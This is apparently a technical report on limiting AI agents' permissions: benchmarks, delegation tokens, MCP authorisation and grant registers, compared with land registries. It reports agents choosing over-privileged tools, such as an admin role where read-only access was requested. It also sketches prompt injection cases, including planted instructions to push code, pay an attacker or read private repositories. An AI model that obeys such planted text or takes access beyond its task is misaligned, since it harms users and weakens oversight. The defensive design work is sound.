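*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a second model to add missing permissions. At the start, a language model that sees only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions writes the permissions for the task. These also fix sensitive arguments, such as who may receive a payment, and ordinary code checks each call against them. If the agent needs a permission that was not granted, a separate model decides whether the user's request justifies adding it. On AgentDojo, with Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence reduced successful attacks from 21.2% to none, while the share of tasks completed without an attack present fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. It was less effective on AgentLAB, a benchmark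 of attacks that unfold over many steps, where the attack success rate fell from 76.3% to 29.4%.

This approach avoids both failed tasks and prompts, but it lets a model widen an agent's access with no person involved. Parkinson and colleagues describe a more cautious 2025 system, Progent, which narrows an agent's policy automatically but requires approval to expand it. This caution fits Saltzer and Schroeder's point that wrongly allowed access is harder to notice than wrongly refused access.

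### Lending permissions for a limited time

An approval often lasts longer than the need for it. Administrators have long dealt with this by granting higher access for a fixed time. Elastic least privilege, a design by Parkinson and colleagues, adapts this idea for agents, which borrow permissions and pay for each minute they hold them.

| Part | What it means | Setting in the example |
|---|---|---|
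| Baseline | Permissions the agent always has, at no cost | Reading issues in A and D |
| Envelope | The most it may hold unless the owner changes the policy | Reading and writing code in all 50 repositories, and opening pull requests |
| Ceiling | What it may never hold, at any price | Deletion, administrative changes, and the combination that the Rule of Two forbids |
| Lease | The longest it may keep a borrowed permission | 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
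| Budget | What it can spend on borrowed permissions | Up to 600 units, refilling at 5 a minute |

When the agent asks for a permission, the program that issues credentials first checks the envelope and the ceiling, and refuses anything outside them. It then works out how much of the budget the agent's borrowed permissions would use per minute. If the budget would last at least ten minutes at that rate, the program issues a credential. Otherwise, it asks the owner. The agent loses the permission when the lease ends or the agent gives it back. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all its borrowed permissions.

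The cost per minute is *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*), summed over all borrowed permissions. As before, the weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made other requests recently, so a burst of requests raises the total. The multiplier *s* rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination of properties. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of those properties the session already has. If the session has one of the three Rule of Two properties, *s* is 1.5, and if it has two, *s* is 3.

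Suppose the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in repository A. The assistant can read public issues, so the session already has untrusted input. This makes *s* 1.5, and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds an outward channel, which raises *s* to 3 for everything the assistant has borrowed. Reading and writing together then use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

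In the simulation, the assistant borrows read access and finds the fault in six minutes, which uses 9 units. It then borrows write access as well. The rate is now 14 units a minute instead of 12 because of the earlier request, so the next six minutes use 84 units. The assistant pushes the fix and returns both permissions, having used 93 units in total. If it had borrowed both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240.

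Most of the saving comes from returning the permissions early. An assistant that borrowed both permissions at the start but returned them after the same 12 minutes would have used 144 units. By this calculation, returning them early saves 96 units and reading before writing saves another 51.

Elastic least privilege is a proposal that nobody has yet tested as a working system. Parkinson and colleagues warn against treating the simulation as an empirical result. They decided how the assistant would behave, so the simulation estimates what a careful agent would save (93 units) but doesn't test whether real agents would be careful.

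The budget limits an agent even if the agent makes no effort to conserve it. In the simulated prompt injection attack, the agent borrows read access to one private repository after another. The rate climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the remaining budget does not cover a ninth repository. The owner then receives a single request for 22 private repositories in the middle of an issue summary, which looks much more suspicious than 22 separate prompts would. But by then the agent has had read access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, long enough to read a lot of code.

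The limits also work only if every request for access passes through the program that issues the credentials. Access through a token stored inside a tool server would not be counted. GitHub already provides some of what the design needs, because it can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

If the agent keeps borrowing the same permission, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. Parkinson and colleagues want this suggestion to start a review, because frequent use shows that the agent needs the permission but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time.

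### Which tool an agent picks

An agent with several permitted tools may use a stronger one than it needs. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, but auto mode stopped it.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how common this is with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three standard tools and three with higher privileges, and any of the six can complete the task. In one, the agent has to change an employee's manager, either through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database and bypassing the checks. The standard tools return temporary errors at first, such as a lost connection, and the agent has up to five turns.

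Six of the 11 models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios before they had tried every standard tool. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Errors caused many of these choices. GPT-5.2 picked a higher-privilege tool first in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one standard tool and in 35 after trying two.

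In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found higher rates when they tested ten models on skills, which are written instructions for a kind of work, including its limits and tools. The models first had to choose the least powerful skill that would do the job, and they failed in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases. Then, given a skill, they had to choose tools that stayed within it, and they failed in 45.2% to 66.6% of cases. These figures include cases where a model gave no usable answer, which made up 14.6 percentage points of GPT-5.5's 62.5% failure rate on tools. The tool test also counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excessive, even a harmless one.

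Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose tools with more privilege than it needed in ToolPrivBench, but it did so in 56% of cases in FORTIS. FORTIS offers at least 56 tools at a time, and the broader ones often need fewer details from the user, which may make the model more likely to choose them. An owner therefore cannot assume that a model that rarely chooses excessive tools on one benchmark will do the same with a different set of tools.

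Agents may choose over-privileged tools because nobody has told them which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) by labelling every tool in ToolPrivBench with its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They ran eight models with the labels, with an instruction to follow least privilege, with both, with neither, and with irrelevant labels giving response times. The labels had the largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B, whose results appear below as percentages of the 544 scenarios.

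| What the model received | Used a stronger tool before trying every standard one | Used a stronger tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| Response times | 42.5 | 78.7 | 19.5 |
| Privilege labels | 19.1 | 73.0 | 21.5 |
| Instruction | 9.9 | 53.5 | 39.5 |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9 | 39.3 | 51.1 |

The labels alone halved the figure in the first column, ToolPrivBench's own measure, but hardly changed the other two. The model mostly used the stronger tool later instead of avoiding it. For instance, when it had to publish an article, it normally tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a stronger tool. With the labels, it tried all three standard tools before switching. When it also had the instruction, it retried the first tool, and the second attempt worked.

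Together, the labels and the instruction increased the share of tasks completed without a stronger tool for seven of the eight models, but for five of the eight that share stayed below a third in every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of those five, usually reported the errors and stopped, which left the task unfinished but did not use excess permissions.

The labels in this test were also better than most organisations could expect, because the costs perfectly separated standard from stronger tools in every scenario. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, two small models kept most of the benefit. This suggests that labels can help even if some are wrong, but also that an agent may follow a false label from an attacker.

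Every standard tool in the benchmark works on the second call, so a host program that automatically repeated failed calls would have removed most of the errors that led agents to stronger tools. If a task never needs the stronger tool, the owner can leave it out of the grant so that the agent can't choose it.

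## Keeping a register of grants and delegations

When an auditor finds that an agent can write to a repository, the grant register should show whether somebody approved that access and on what terms. The register needs one record for each agent and a separate one for each grant, because an agent usually outlasts its permissions. Microsoft recommends keeping an agent's identity stable and putting time limits on its roles, tokens and approvals.

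The agent's record describes how the agent is set up, while the grant's record describes a single decision to grant a permission. In the first record, Surapani and colleagues would include the agent's model, tools, stored memory, right to create sub-agents, owner and operator.

### One complete entry

Suppose the user of the coding assistant, here called Dana, has asked it to fix the failing build in repository A. The assistant has found the fault and needs to push a correction. The register entry for this grant could look like this:

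| Field | Entry | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Coding assistant 7, configuration 12 | Whether its model, instructions or tools have changed since |
| Owner | Dana | Whether she still works there and answers for the agent |
| Grantor | Dana | Who made the decision |
| Grantor's right to grant | Write access to A; team policy lets maintainers lend it to agents | Whether she had the permission and could pass it on |
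| Operation | Push commits | Whether the credential allows other operations |
| Resource | Repository A | Whether the credential works elsewhere |
| Limits on arguments | Branches whose names begin with "fix/"; the host enforces this | Whether another route avoids the host |
| Purpose | Repair the build reported in issue 212 | Whether the task needed this permission |
| Start and expiry | 6 October 2026, 10:00 to 10:20, or earlier if the build passes | Whether the credential outlives the grant |
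| Right to delegate | To one sub-agent, which may not delegate further | Whether the chain is longer than this |
| Credential | GitHub token with fingerprint 9c41, valid until 11:00 | Whether GitHub's own list agrees |
| Revocation | Dana or the security team, through GitHub; not revoked | Who ended the grant, when and why |

To grant a permission, Dana must hold it and be allowed to lend it. The second condition corresponds to the copy flag in Lampson's access matrix. Without a record of the grantor's right to grant, an entry doesn't show whether the grant was valid.

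The register entry describes narrower access than the credential allows. GitHub's token is limited to a named repository and a kind of access, but not to a branch, so a program that obtains the token and bypasses the host can push to other branches. The token also works for 40 minutes after the grant expires. Surapani and colleagues warn that a token can remain valid after the agent has finished the task it was issued for.

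The register should record the operation and resource in a form that ordinary software can enforce, while the purpose can be a sentence for people to read. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) recommend this division because words such as "sensitive data" mean different things in different contexts. They suggest that a language model could turn a user's instructions into exact rules. For example, a user might allow access to a project's folders but not its financial ones. The model would list the allowed and excluded folders, and the user would correct the list before it took effect.

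The version field matters because an agent can gain abilities without a new grant. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gets tools for email or payments. They would require fresh approval when someone adds a tool or changes its description. They also separate retiring an agent from deleting its record, since an auditor may need the record long after the agent has stopped.

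### How permissions pass along a chain

Many online services use the OAuth 2.0 standard to let a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. In an example from South and colleagues, a traveller lets a calendar service read an itinerary held by an airline. The traveller logs in and agrees, an authorisation server issues an access token, and the calendar service presents the token to the airline.

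That exchange involves one person, one program and one service. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that access is delegated only once. The coding assistant may need a longer chain, in which Dana gives it a task, it passes part to a sub-agent, the sub-agent calls the GitHub MCP server, and the server sends a request to GitHub.

Information can disappear at each step. The assistant may give the sub-agent only a summary that omits a restriction. If the sub-agent's credential identifies only the running software, nobody can connect its request to what Dana approved.

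The type of credential determines how much of the chain an auditor can recover:

| Credential | What the service learns | What an auditor can reconstruct | Effect of revoking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The account's name | That somebody or something using the account acted | Stops every agent that shares it |
| Borrowed user token | Dana's identity | That Dana, or a program holding her token, acted | Stops everything that uses the token |
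| On-behalf-of token | Dana's identity and the agent's | Who acted for whom, as far as the issuer recorded it | Can stop the agent without affecting Dana |
| Macaroon | The permission and the conditions added to it | The limits at each step, but not necessarily who added them | Revoking the original stops every narrower copy |

An organisation can recover some missing information from other logs, but these help little when agents share an account. Microsoft warns that sharing secrets between agents erases accountability and makes revocation slow and incomplete. A borrowed user token at least identifies a person, but an investigator may then blame that person for something the agent did.

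On-behalf-of tokens address this by including both identities. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can trade one token for another. The new token can support impersonation, where it identifies only the user to the service, or delegation, where it also identifies the program acting for the user. An auditor therefore has to check which type the authorisation server issues.

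With several agents, the token can contain a nested list of earlier actors. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the existing standard has no common rules for preserving or validating this list across exchanges. Their draft proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they reveal and whether a recipient can verify it. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* adds that the individual steps are not signed, so the list alone does not prove that each delegation happened.

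### Credentials that can only become narrower

A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, that later holders cannot remove. The issuer uses a secret key *k* to compute a tag, *t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier). HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. To add a caveat, a holder computes *t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, caveat) and passes on the identifier, the caveat and *t*₁, but not *t*₀.

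A recipient can add another caveat in the same way. Removing the earlier one would require *t*₀, which the recipient does not have. The issuer repeats the calculation from *k* and accepts the request only if the final tag matches and every caveat is satisfied.

The assistant could give its sub-agent a macaroon whose caveats allow access only to "fix/" branches in repository A, and only until 10:20. The program that checks the macaroon has to be able to interpret these caveats. GitHub's tokens do not work this way, so Dana's team would need a gateway that checks the macaroon and holds the GitHub token without sharing it.

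A macaroon does not show who added a caveat, since any holder can add one, or whether the original permission was appropriate. Zhou and Zhang note that cryptography can stop a later delegation from widening access, but that some systems rely on a model to choose the initial scope. If the model chooses too broad a scope, every later holder may have excess permissions even though none has exceeded what it received.

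### Signed delegations and a central graph

South and colleagues propose a credential that resembles a portable register entry. Dana would log in to an identity provider and register the assistant there. She would then sign a delegation token that refers to one token identifying her and another identifying the assistant. The delegation token would contain the limits, an expiry time and an address for checking whether she had revoked it. It could also specify where a service should record the assistant's actions.

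A service that trusts the identity provider could verify all three tokens before granting access. This would show that Dana had approved the delegation, but not that she had the right to grant that access. The service would have to check that against its own rules. For longer chains, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that services validate every step and reject any that gives an agent more access than the delegator has.

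Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, take a different approach because a token's contents stay fixed after someone issues it. They store delegations in a central graph and check the graph at each request. An agent *a* may perform operation *r* on resource *o* only if all three of these conditions hold:

- Some person *u* may perform *r* on *o*.
- A chain of valid delegations leads from *u* to *a*.
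- The agent has an active session in a scope that covers *o*, such as the right department or project.

In one example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a document reader. The reader can open a design document because Alice has access to it, the delegation chain is valid, and the reader has a session in the right department. If Alice's delegation expires, the reader's next access check fails unless another valid chain supports the same access.

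Ibrahim and Li write that if the document contains a planted instruction to push code, the reader cannot obey it because the reader has only a read delegation. But the basic delegation relation in their model does not specify an operation, and their proof requires only that a valid chain exists. If Alice can both read documents and push code, a condition on the delegation or a separate scope has to prevent the reader from pushing. An auditor should look for that restriction at every step in the chain.

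Checking the graph for each request can be fast. In the largest test, which used a synthetic document store with about 786,000 relations, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, about 30% longer than without the agent relations. The mean more than doubled because some checks were much slower. Like elastic least privilege, this design cannot stop an agent that holds a token GitHub accepts directly.

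### What MCP requires

The July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) cover part of this chain, but authorisation remains optional. A server reached over the web should follow the rules if it supports authorisation. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, the settings of the machine or process it runs in. The rules do not limit what such a credential can access or how long it lasts, so it could be Dana's classic GitHub token.

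For web servers that support authorisation, the client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens that were not issued for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token on to another service. The GitHub MCP server therefore needs a separate token for GitHub. This prevents a token meant for one service from working at another, but an auditor has to connect two tokens to follow one action. The authorisation rules do not set a format for recording that connection.

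An agent's access can grow as it requests extra permissions. If a token lacks a required scope, the server should refuse the request and list the scopes the request needs. The client then asks for those scopes along with all the ones it requested before. Suppose the assistant starts by reading issues, then needs to read code and later to push. Its third token covers all three, and the procedure has no step for giving any of them up. The authorisation server can still refuse the larger request or ask Dana to approve it.

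*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) says this accumulation supports long-running work because the agent keeps the permissions it needs for earlier operations. The specification also explains how clients can request refresh tokens, which let them get new access tokens without another login. It recommends short-lived access tokens, but an agent with a refresh token can keep its access for much longer than one access token lasts. A register entry therefore needs to cover both the access token and the refresh token.

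### Authority drift in three steps

Surapani and colleagues use the term authority drift for permissions that become broader, longer-lived or harder to attribute as they pass along a chain of delegation. An auditor can test each step by comparing what one party received with what it passed on. The permissions passed on should be the same or fewer, they should expire no later, and the list of people and agents involved should still be complete.

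The build repair could go wrong as follows:

| Stage | Permission | Expiry | Identities attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's decision in the register | Push to "fix/" branches in A | 10:20 | Dana and the assistant |
| 1. Dana's delegation reaches the assistant as a token | Write to any branch in A | 11:00 | Dana and the assistant |
| 2. The assistant gives the token to its sub-agent | Write to any branch in A | 11:00 | Dana and the assistant |
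| 3. The MCP server calls GitHub with its own stored token | Write to all 50 repositories | None | Dana |

The token issued at the first step is broader and lasts longer than Dana intended. The permission and expiry stay the same at the second step, but the token does not identify the sub-agent that will use it. The MCP server then makes all three problems worse by using a classic token. Unless the server limits which repositories the sub-agent can request, the sub-agent can reach private code unrelated to the build. The server still complies with the ban on passing tokens through, because it used a different token.

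The auditor should also compare the last credential in the chain with the original register entry, because comparing only neighbouring steps would miss some drift. The sub-agent receives no more access than the assistant had, but it still has more than Dana approved.

Access can also drift. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad role for reading, then wants it to fix the problems it finds. The team adds write access without rethinking the role, and nobody revisits the decision. A register makes this drift easier to notice if each expansion gets a new entry with its own purpose and expiry. If the team edits the old entry instead, the auditor sees only the latest permissions and cannot tell when or why they grew.

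### Matching the register to issued credentials

To find unrecorded drift, the auditor lists existing credentials and matches them to the register. The lists come from the systems that issue tokens, such as GitHub, the organisation's identity provider and any authorisation servers. For each credential, the auditor needs an identifier or fingerprint, the account, the scope, the expiry and, where available, the program that uses it. The register should never contain the secret itself, because anyone who could read the register could then use the credential.

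| What the comparison finds | Possible explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A credential with no entry | An unrecorded grant, or a token left over from a test | Find its user and the person who created it |
| An entry with no credential | The grant has ended, or the agent uses something else | Check which credential the agent presents |
| A credential broader or longer-lived than its entry | The issuer offers only coarse scopes, or someone widened it | Narrow the credential, or have the owner decide on the excess |
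| One credential in several entries | Agents share it | Issue a separate credential for each agent |

In Dana's case, the one-hour token matches an entry but is broader and lasts longer. The MCP server's classic token has no entry. Even if one were added, the assistant could still reach 49 repositories it does not need for this task.

A central identity system can make the lists more complete. With Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the employer's identity provider controls which MCP servers each employee can reach, so administrators can grant and revoke connections in one place. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced in June that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. But InfoQ (2026) notes that the extension controls only the connection and its scope, and does not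 inspect what the agent does after receiving a token.

Issuers' lists show that a token exists, but not how many programs hold a copy, and an employer may be unable to list tokens that staff created in personal accounts. The auditor therefore also has to search the places where agents run, including the environment settings of local MCP servers. A vault reduces this work by keeping the credentials and giving agents only references to them. The vault's administrator can then list which agents have access to each credential, as long as nobody has stored a copy elsewhere.

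### Agents with no entry or owner

Surapani and colleagues use the term "shadow agent" for an agent that can use tools but that its organisation has not registered. It may be an assistant an employee connected to a work account, or a script somebody wrote for one project and left running. The services it uses may receive only a generic key, which does not show that an agent is involved.

Shadow agents typically get access through user-delegated permissions, shared keys, or credentials stored on a local machine. To find delegated permissions, the auditor can use the identity provider to list the applications that employees have connected to their accounts. The administrator of a shared key can ask every team to name the programs that use it, then replace the key and see which unnamed programs stop working. This can interrupt legitimate work, so the administrator should schedule the replacement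 and have a way to restore access. On local machines, the auditor can search for MCP configuration files and stored tokens.

An agent can also be listed in the register but have no real owner. The auditor should compare the owner field with the staff directory to find people who have left or changed jobs, then ask the remaining owners to confirm what their agents are for. A team mailbox is a weak entry in the owner field because no particular person has to respond.

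Finding these agents once will not keep the register complete if registration is slow. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy procedures encourage people to create agents without telling anyone. They recommend making registration easy and issuing narrow credentials during registration. An employee who can get a working token in minutes by completing a register entry has less reason to copy an old token.

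## Comparing the register with land and title records

The register entry for Dana's assistant ends its access to repository A at 10:20, but GitHub keeps accepting the token until 11:00. Land registries have dealt with such gaps since long before computers existed. In one of their two main designs, the register stores evidence of people's rights, while in the other the entry itself gives a person the right.

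### Deeds and titles

Before England had land registries, no official list showed who owned what. *The Transfer of What?* (Keenan, 2023) explains that courts decided only which party in a dispute had the better claim. To transfer land, solicitors assembled a chain of deeds that went back as far as possible.

A deeds register stores these documents in one place. Each deed records a single transaction, such as Ann's sale of a field to Ben, but does not prove that Ann had the right to sell it. Anyone buying from Ben has to read the earlier deeds in order and check every transfer. Moss and Beck (2022), in *What is the issue with land registration?*, point out that buyers must repeat this work at each sale, which can be slow and costly. The advantage is that each search takes account of cancelled deeds and current law. France, South Africa and the Netherlands still rely on deeds.

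With a title register, the registrar interprets each transaction once and enters the result. Ben then owns the field because the register names him as its owner. Robert Torrens introduced this system in South Australia in 1858, and many other places adopted it. It has three principles:

- **Mirror:** the register accurately reflects who holds which rights.
- **Curtain:** buyers rely on the current entry and do not look behind it at earlier deeds.
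- **Insurance:** the state compensates people who lose out through fraud or the registrar's mistakes.

The registered owner gets a title that older claims can't normally defeat, but a wrong entry can deprive the rightful owner of the land. In England and Wales, *Part 6 Registration* of the Land Registration Act 2002 treats anyone registered as owner as holding the legal estate, even if they otherwise would not. The *Land Registration Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* confirm that this applies even when the registration was based on a forged transfer. However, Today's Conveyancer, a trade publication, argues that later court decisions have significantly undermined this rule.

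### Rights that bind without an entry

The land register is also incomplete. Schedule 3 of the *Land Registration Act 2002* lists interests that bind a buyer in England and Wales even though the register does not show them. Several of these interests have rough equivalents for AI agents.

| Interest that binds the buyer | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Most leases of seven years or less | A short-lived token that still works after someone deletes the grant |
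| An interest of somebody who occupies the land | A running program with a stored credential |
| A right of way that the buyer knew of or could have seen, or that someone used in the past year | An old connection through which one system still reaches another |
| A public right | Reading a public repository, which needs no grant |
| A local land charge, such as a planning restriction | An organisation-wide rule that limits what the agent's token can do |

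Planning and conservation agencies also keep their own records of what owners may do. Beck, Alderson and colleagues note in *Land Registration and the Trusted Intermediary* that these restrictions override a title certificate even though they do not appear on it. An agent's permissions are similarly spread across GitHub, the identity provider and the host's settings.

The law gives a careful land buyer some protection. An occupier's interest does not bind a buyer who did not know of it if a reasonably careful inspection would not have revealed the occupation. It also does not bind a buyer who asked the occupier, if the occupier did not disclose it when they could reasonably have been expected to. A repository owner has no such protection from a hidden token, which works however carefully the owner has searched, so an auditor has to search more thoroughly than a land buyer does.

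Lawmakers have shortened the list of unregistered interests by setting a deadline. According to HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 66*, several old interests, including manorial rights and rights concerning the repair of church chancels, lost their automatic protection at midnight on 12 October 2013. People who register a transfer must also disclose certain unregistered interests, as HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 41, supplement 6* explains. An organisation could copy both measures by requiring anyone who registers an agent to declare the stored credentials the agent can use, and by announcing a date after which it will cancel every unregistered token. Cancelling tokens is harsher than the 2013 change, so the organisation should first find out which legitimate programs depend on those tokens.

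### Rights of use and rights of control

A person can hold some rights over land but not others. In 1992 the political scientists Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom distinguished five rights people may have over a shared resource such as a fishery.

| Right | In a fishery | For an agent using a repository |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Entering the fishing ground | Connecting and listing what is there |
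| Withdrawal | Catching fish | Reading or copying files |
| Management | Setting rules for fishing and improving the ground | Changing files and settings |
| Exclusion | Deciding who may enter | Adding and removing collaborators |
| Alienation | Selling or leasing the rights of management and exclusion | Transferring control of the repository to somebody else |

Schlager and Ostrom arranged these rights into positions, from an authorised user with the first two to an owner with all five. The positions resemble tiers that run from reading to administering. They also separate using a resource from deciding how others may use it, which many agent tiers do not do clearly. For example, pushing a commit and removing a branch protection rule are both changes, but removing the rule also affects what everybody else can do, so an owner should put it in a higher tier.

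The mapping is inexact in other ways. Catching a fish leaves fewer for others, whereas copying a file leaves the original intact, and the harm comes from disclosing its contents. The ladder has no rung for sending data to outsiders or running commands. Delegation also differs from a sale, because Dana keeps her own access when she lends it to the assistant. A lease is closer, though a landlord normally gives up use of the property during the lease.

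Schlager and Ostrom also distinguished rights in law from rights in practice. In one of their examples, lobster fishers in Maine kept outsiders away from local fishing grounds although state law gave them no right to do so. Someone who read only the law would not have learned who controlled the fishing.

Nominal and effective permissions differ in a similar way, but the comparison has limits. The fishers' control depended on other people knowing about it and respecting it, whereas an agent can have an effective permission that nobody knows about. A court can also enforce a legal right, but if a grant doesn't work because the token has expired, the register entry alone doesn't let the agent make GitHub accept the call.

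### When the entry decides access

A title register is reliable because the right depends on the entry. *Property Registries* adds that judges rely on the register's evidence when they settle competing claims to land. For agents, the program that allows or refuses a call fills the judge's role. If that program reads the grant register, the entry determines what the agent can do. Otherwise, the register is closer to a file of deeds, because the agent's access does not depend on the entry.

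GitHub's list of who may use a repository already works much like a title register, because GitHub checks it at each request. But the coding assistant uses Dana's identity, so the list doesn't show what access she has lent the assistant. Her team's grant register does, and it could work in either way.

Suppose first that the team puts a gateway between its agents and GitHub. The gateway holds the only token that can write to repository A, and it checks the register before forwarding each push. At 10:12 the assistant pushes a correction to a "fix/" branch, and the gateway forwards the push because it finds a valid entry. At 10:25 the gateway refuses another push, even though GitHub would still accept the token. If the security team had deleted the entry at 10:15, the gateway would have refused every push after that. As long as all writes go through the gateway, the assistant's nominal and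 effective permissions to write to A are the same.

This arrangement also makes mistakes in the register more serious. If Dana types B instead of A, and the gateway can also write to B, the assistant gets access to the wrong repository and cannot repair the build. The entry reliably shows what the assistant can do, but it may not match what Dana intended. Editing the register therefore belongs in the top tier, like any other action that changes permissions.

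Beck and colleagues list four conditions that a change to a land register should meet, and the gateway's register could apply all of them:

| Condition for a change to the land register | Equivalent check for a grant |
|---|---|
| The request identifies exactly what is to change | The entry names one repository and one operation |
| The holder of the right consents | Dana has approved the entry |
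| The person granting the right has the power to do so | Dana has write access and may lend it |
| The recipient has the legal capacity to receive it | The assistant's tier allows it to push |

These checks would stop a stranger from granting access to A, but they would not catch Dana's typing error if she could also lend access to B.

Now suppose the team keeps the same entry in a spreadsheet and the assistant holds the GitHub token itself. If the security team deletes the row at 10:15, the assistant can still push until 11:00. To find out who can write to A at 10:25, an auditor has to trace every token that covers A, from the person who created it to the programs that hold copies. This is like tracing a chain of deeds, because each record covers only one step. If Dana had typed B instead of A in the spreadsheet, the error would have misled the auditor but wouldn't have given the assistant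 access to B.

A valid deed can transfer land from seller to buyer, but a row in the spreadsheet gives the assistant no access until somebody issues a token. The row is still useful as evidence of what Dana approved and why.

An organisation that builds a gateway should also keep the old decisions. Moss and Beck write that a title register shows the result but not how it was reached, which an auditor needs to know to judge whether a grant was valid. Scotland has moved in this direction with land. It introduced a title register after nearly 400 years with a deeds register, and adopted a hybrid of the two 33 years later.

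A register can also show how well founded each entry is. The *Land Registration Act 2002* lets the registrar give a freehold one of three classes of title. Absolute title is for claims that a competent adviser could tell a willing buyer to accept, qualified title is for claims with a significant reservation, and possessory title is for people who are in possession of the land but do not qualify for any other class. A grant register could similarly use three labels, for entries where somebody has traced the approval and matched it to a credential, entries that rest only on the owner's word, and entries where an auditor found the agent using the permission but could find no approval. The last label should start an investigation and should not turn the agent's past use into a right.

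A gateway, like elastic least privilege, cannot control calls that bypass it, such as any the MCP server still makes with its classic token.

### A public registry of agents' permissions

Dana's team can check its register, but a supplier that receives an order from the team's purchasing agent cannot, so the supplier has to work out whether the agent may commit the team to the purchase. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, deals with this through actual and apparent authority. Actual authority comes from what the person or company has told the agent it may do. Apparent authority comes from what an outsider can reasonably conclude from how that person or company behaves.

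Suppose the team limits the purchasing agent to $100 per order but has paid for several $500 orders the agent placed. A supplier might reasonably conclude that the agent may spend $500, and the team might have to pay for another such order despite its private limit. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe that disputes over an agent's authority often depend on facts outsiders cannot see, such as what a company's board authorised. They propose a public registry in which a supplier could look up the limit before accepting the order.

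Their registry would list "A-corps", or algorithmic corporations. An A-corp would be a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. The registry would record each A-corp's owners and its public keys, which let outsiders check the signatures that its agents make with matching private keys. An order would then go through three steps:

1. The agent signs the order with its private key.
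2. The supplier checks the signature against the public key in the registry.
3. The supplier looks up what that key permits, such as which assets the agent may trade, in which market, up to what sum and until when.

A $12,000 order fails the check if the limit is $10,000, just as a card payment fails when it exceeds the cardholder's limit. The supplier would no longer have to guess the agent's authority from past behaviour. Arbel and colleagues write that the signature check would take milliseconds and that websites already use similar technology to prove their identity.

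The registry, like the team's spreadsheet, is useful only if people read it. Arbel and colleagues expect that some businesses would avoid checking because it costs money or because they would rather not know. They therefore want the law to require registration for agents that take economically significant actions, and to make businesses verify the agents they deal with. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. Neither version would help a pedestrian check a self-driving car before a collision, although the registry could help identify the owner afterwards.

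Under the proposal, using a valid credential has legal consequences regardless of what the owner intended. An A-corp could not escape a contract by arguing that one of its sub-agents had disobeyed instructions. This protects the supplier as title registration protects a buyer, and it makes the A-corp bear the loss if it gives a credential to the wrong agent.

### Limits of the comparison

Land changes hands slowly enough for a registrar to record each transfer in time. When a sale triggers first registration in England and Wales, the buyer normally has two months to apply. In the simulation of elastic least privilege, the coding assistant needed write access for only six minutes. A public registry could update that quickly, but every business would have to check it before each action. Arbel and colleagues also describe limited tokens that an A-corp's managing agent could issue to its sub-agents.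 Putting short-lived limits in those tokens would mean fewer registry updates, but a business that checked only the token could miss an early cancellation.

Bell and Parchomovsky argue in *Of Property and Information* that registries work best for things whose defining features are hard to alter, such as land and unique works of art. An AI agent, by contrast, is easy to copy and change. Arbel and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by registering companies and keys, so a supplier does not need to know whether two copies count as the same agent. But someone can also copy a private key, and the registry would accept a signature from either copy.

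A registry also lacks most of the context that makes an action right or wrong. In the earlier example, a user asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, and a planted note contains an instruction to pay Eve. If the agent's limit is $2,000, both payments pass the check. The registry also has no record of whether the agent has just read private data, which matters under the Rule of Two when the agent tries to send a message. Adding every user's requests and session history would make the registry more informative but would also publish a great deal of private information.

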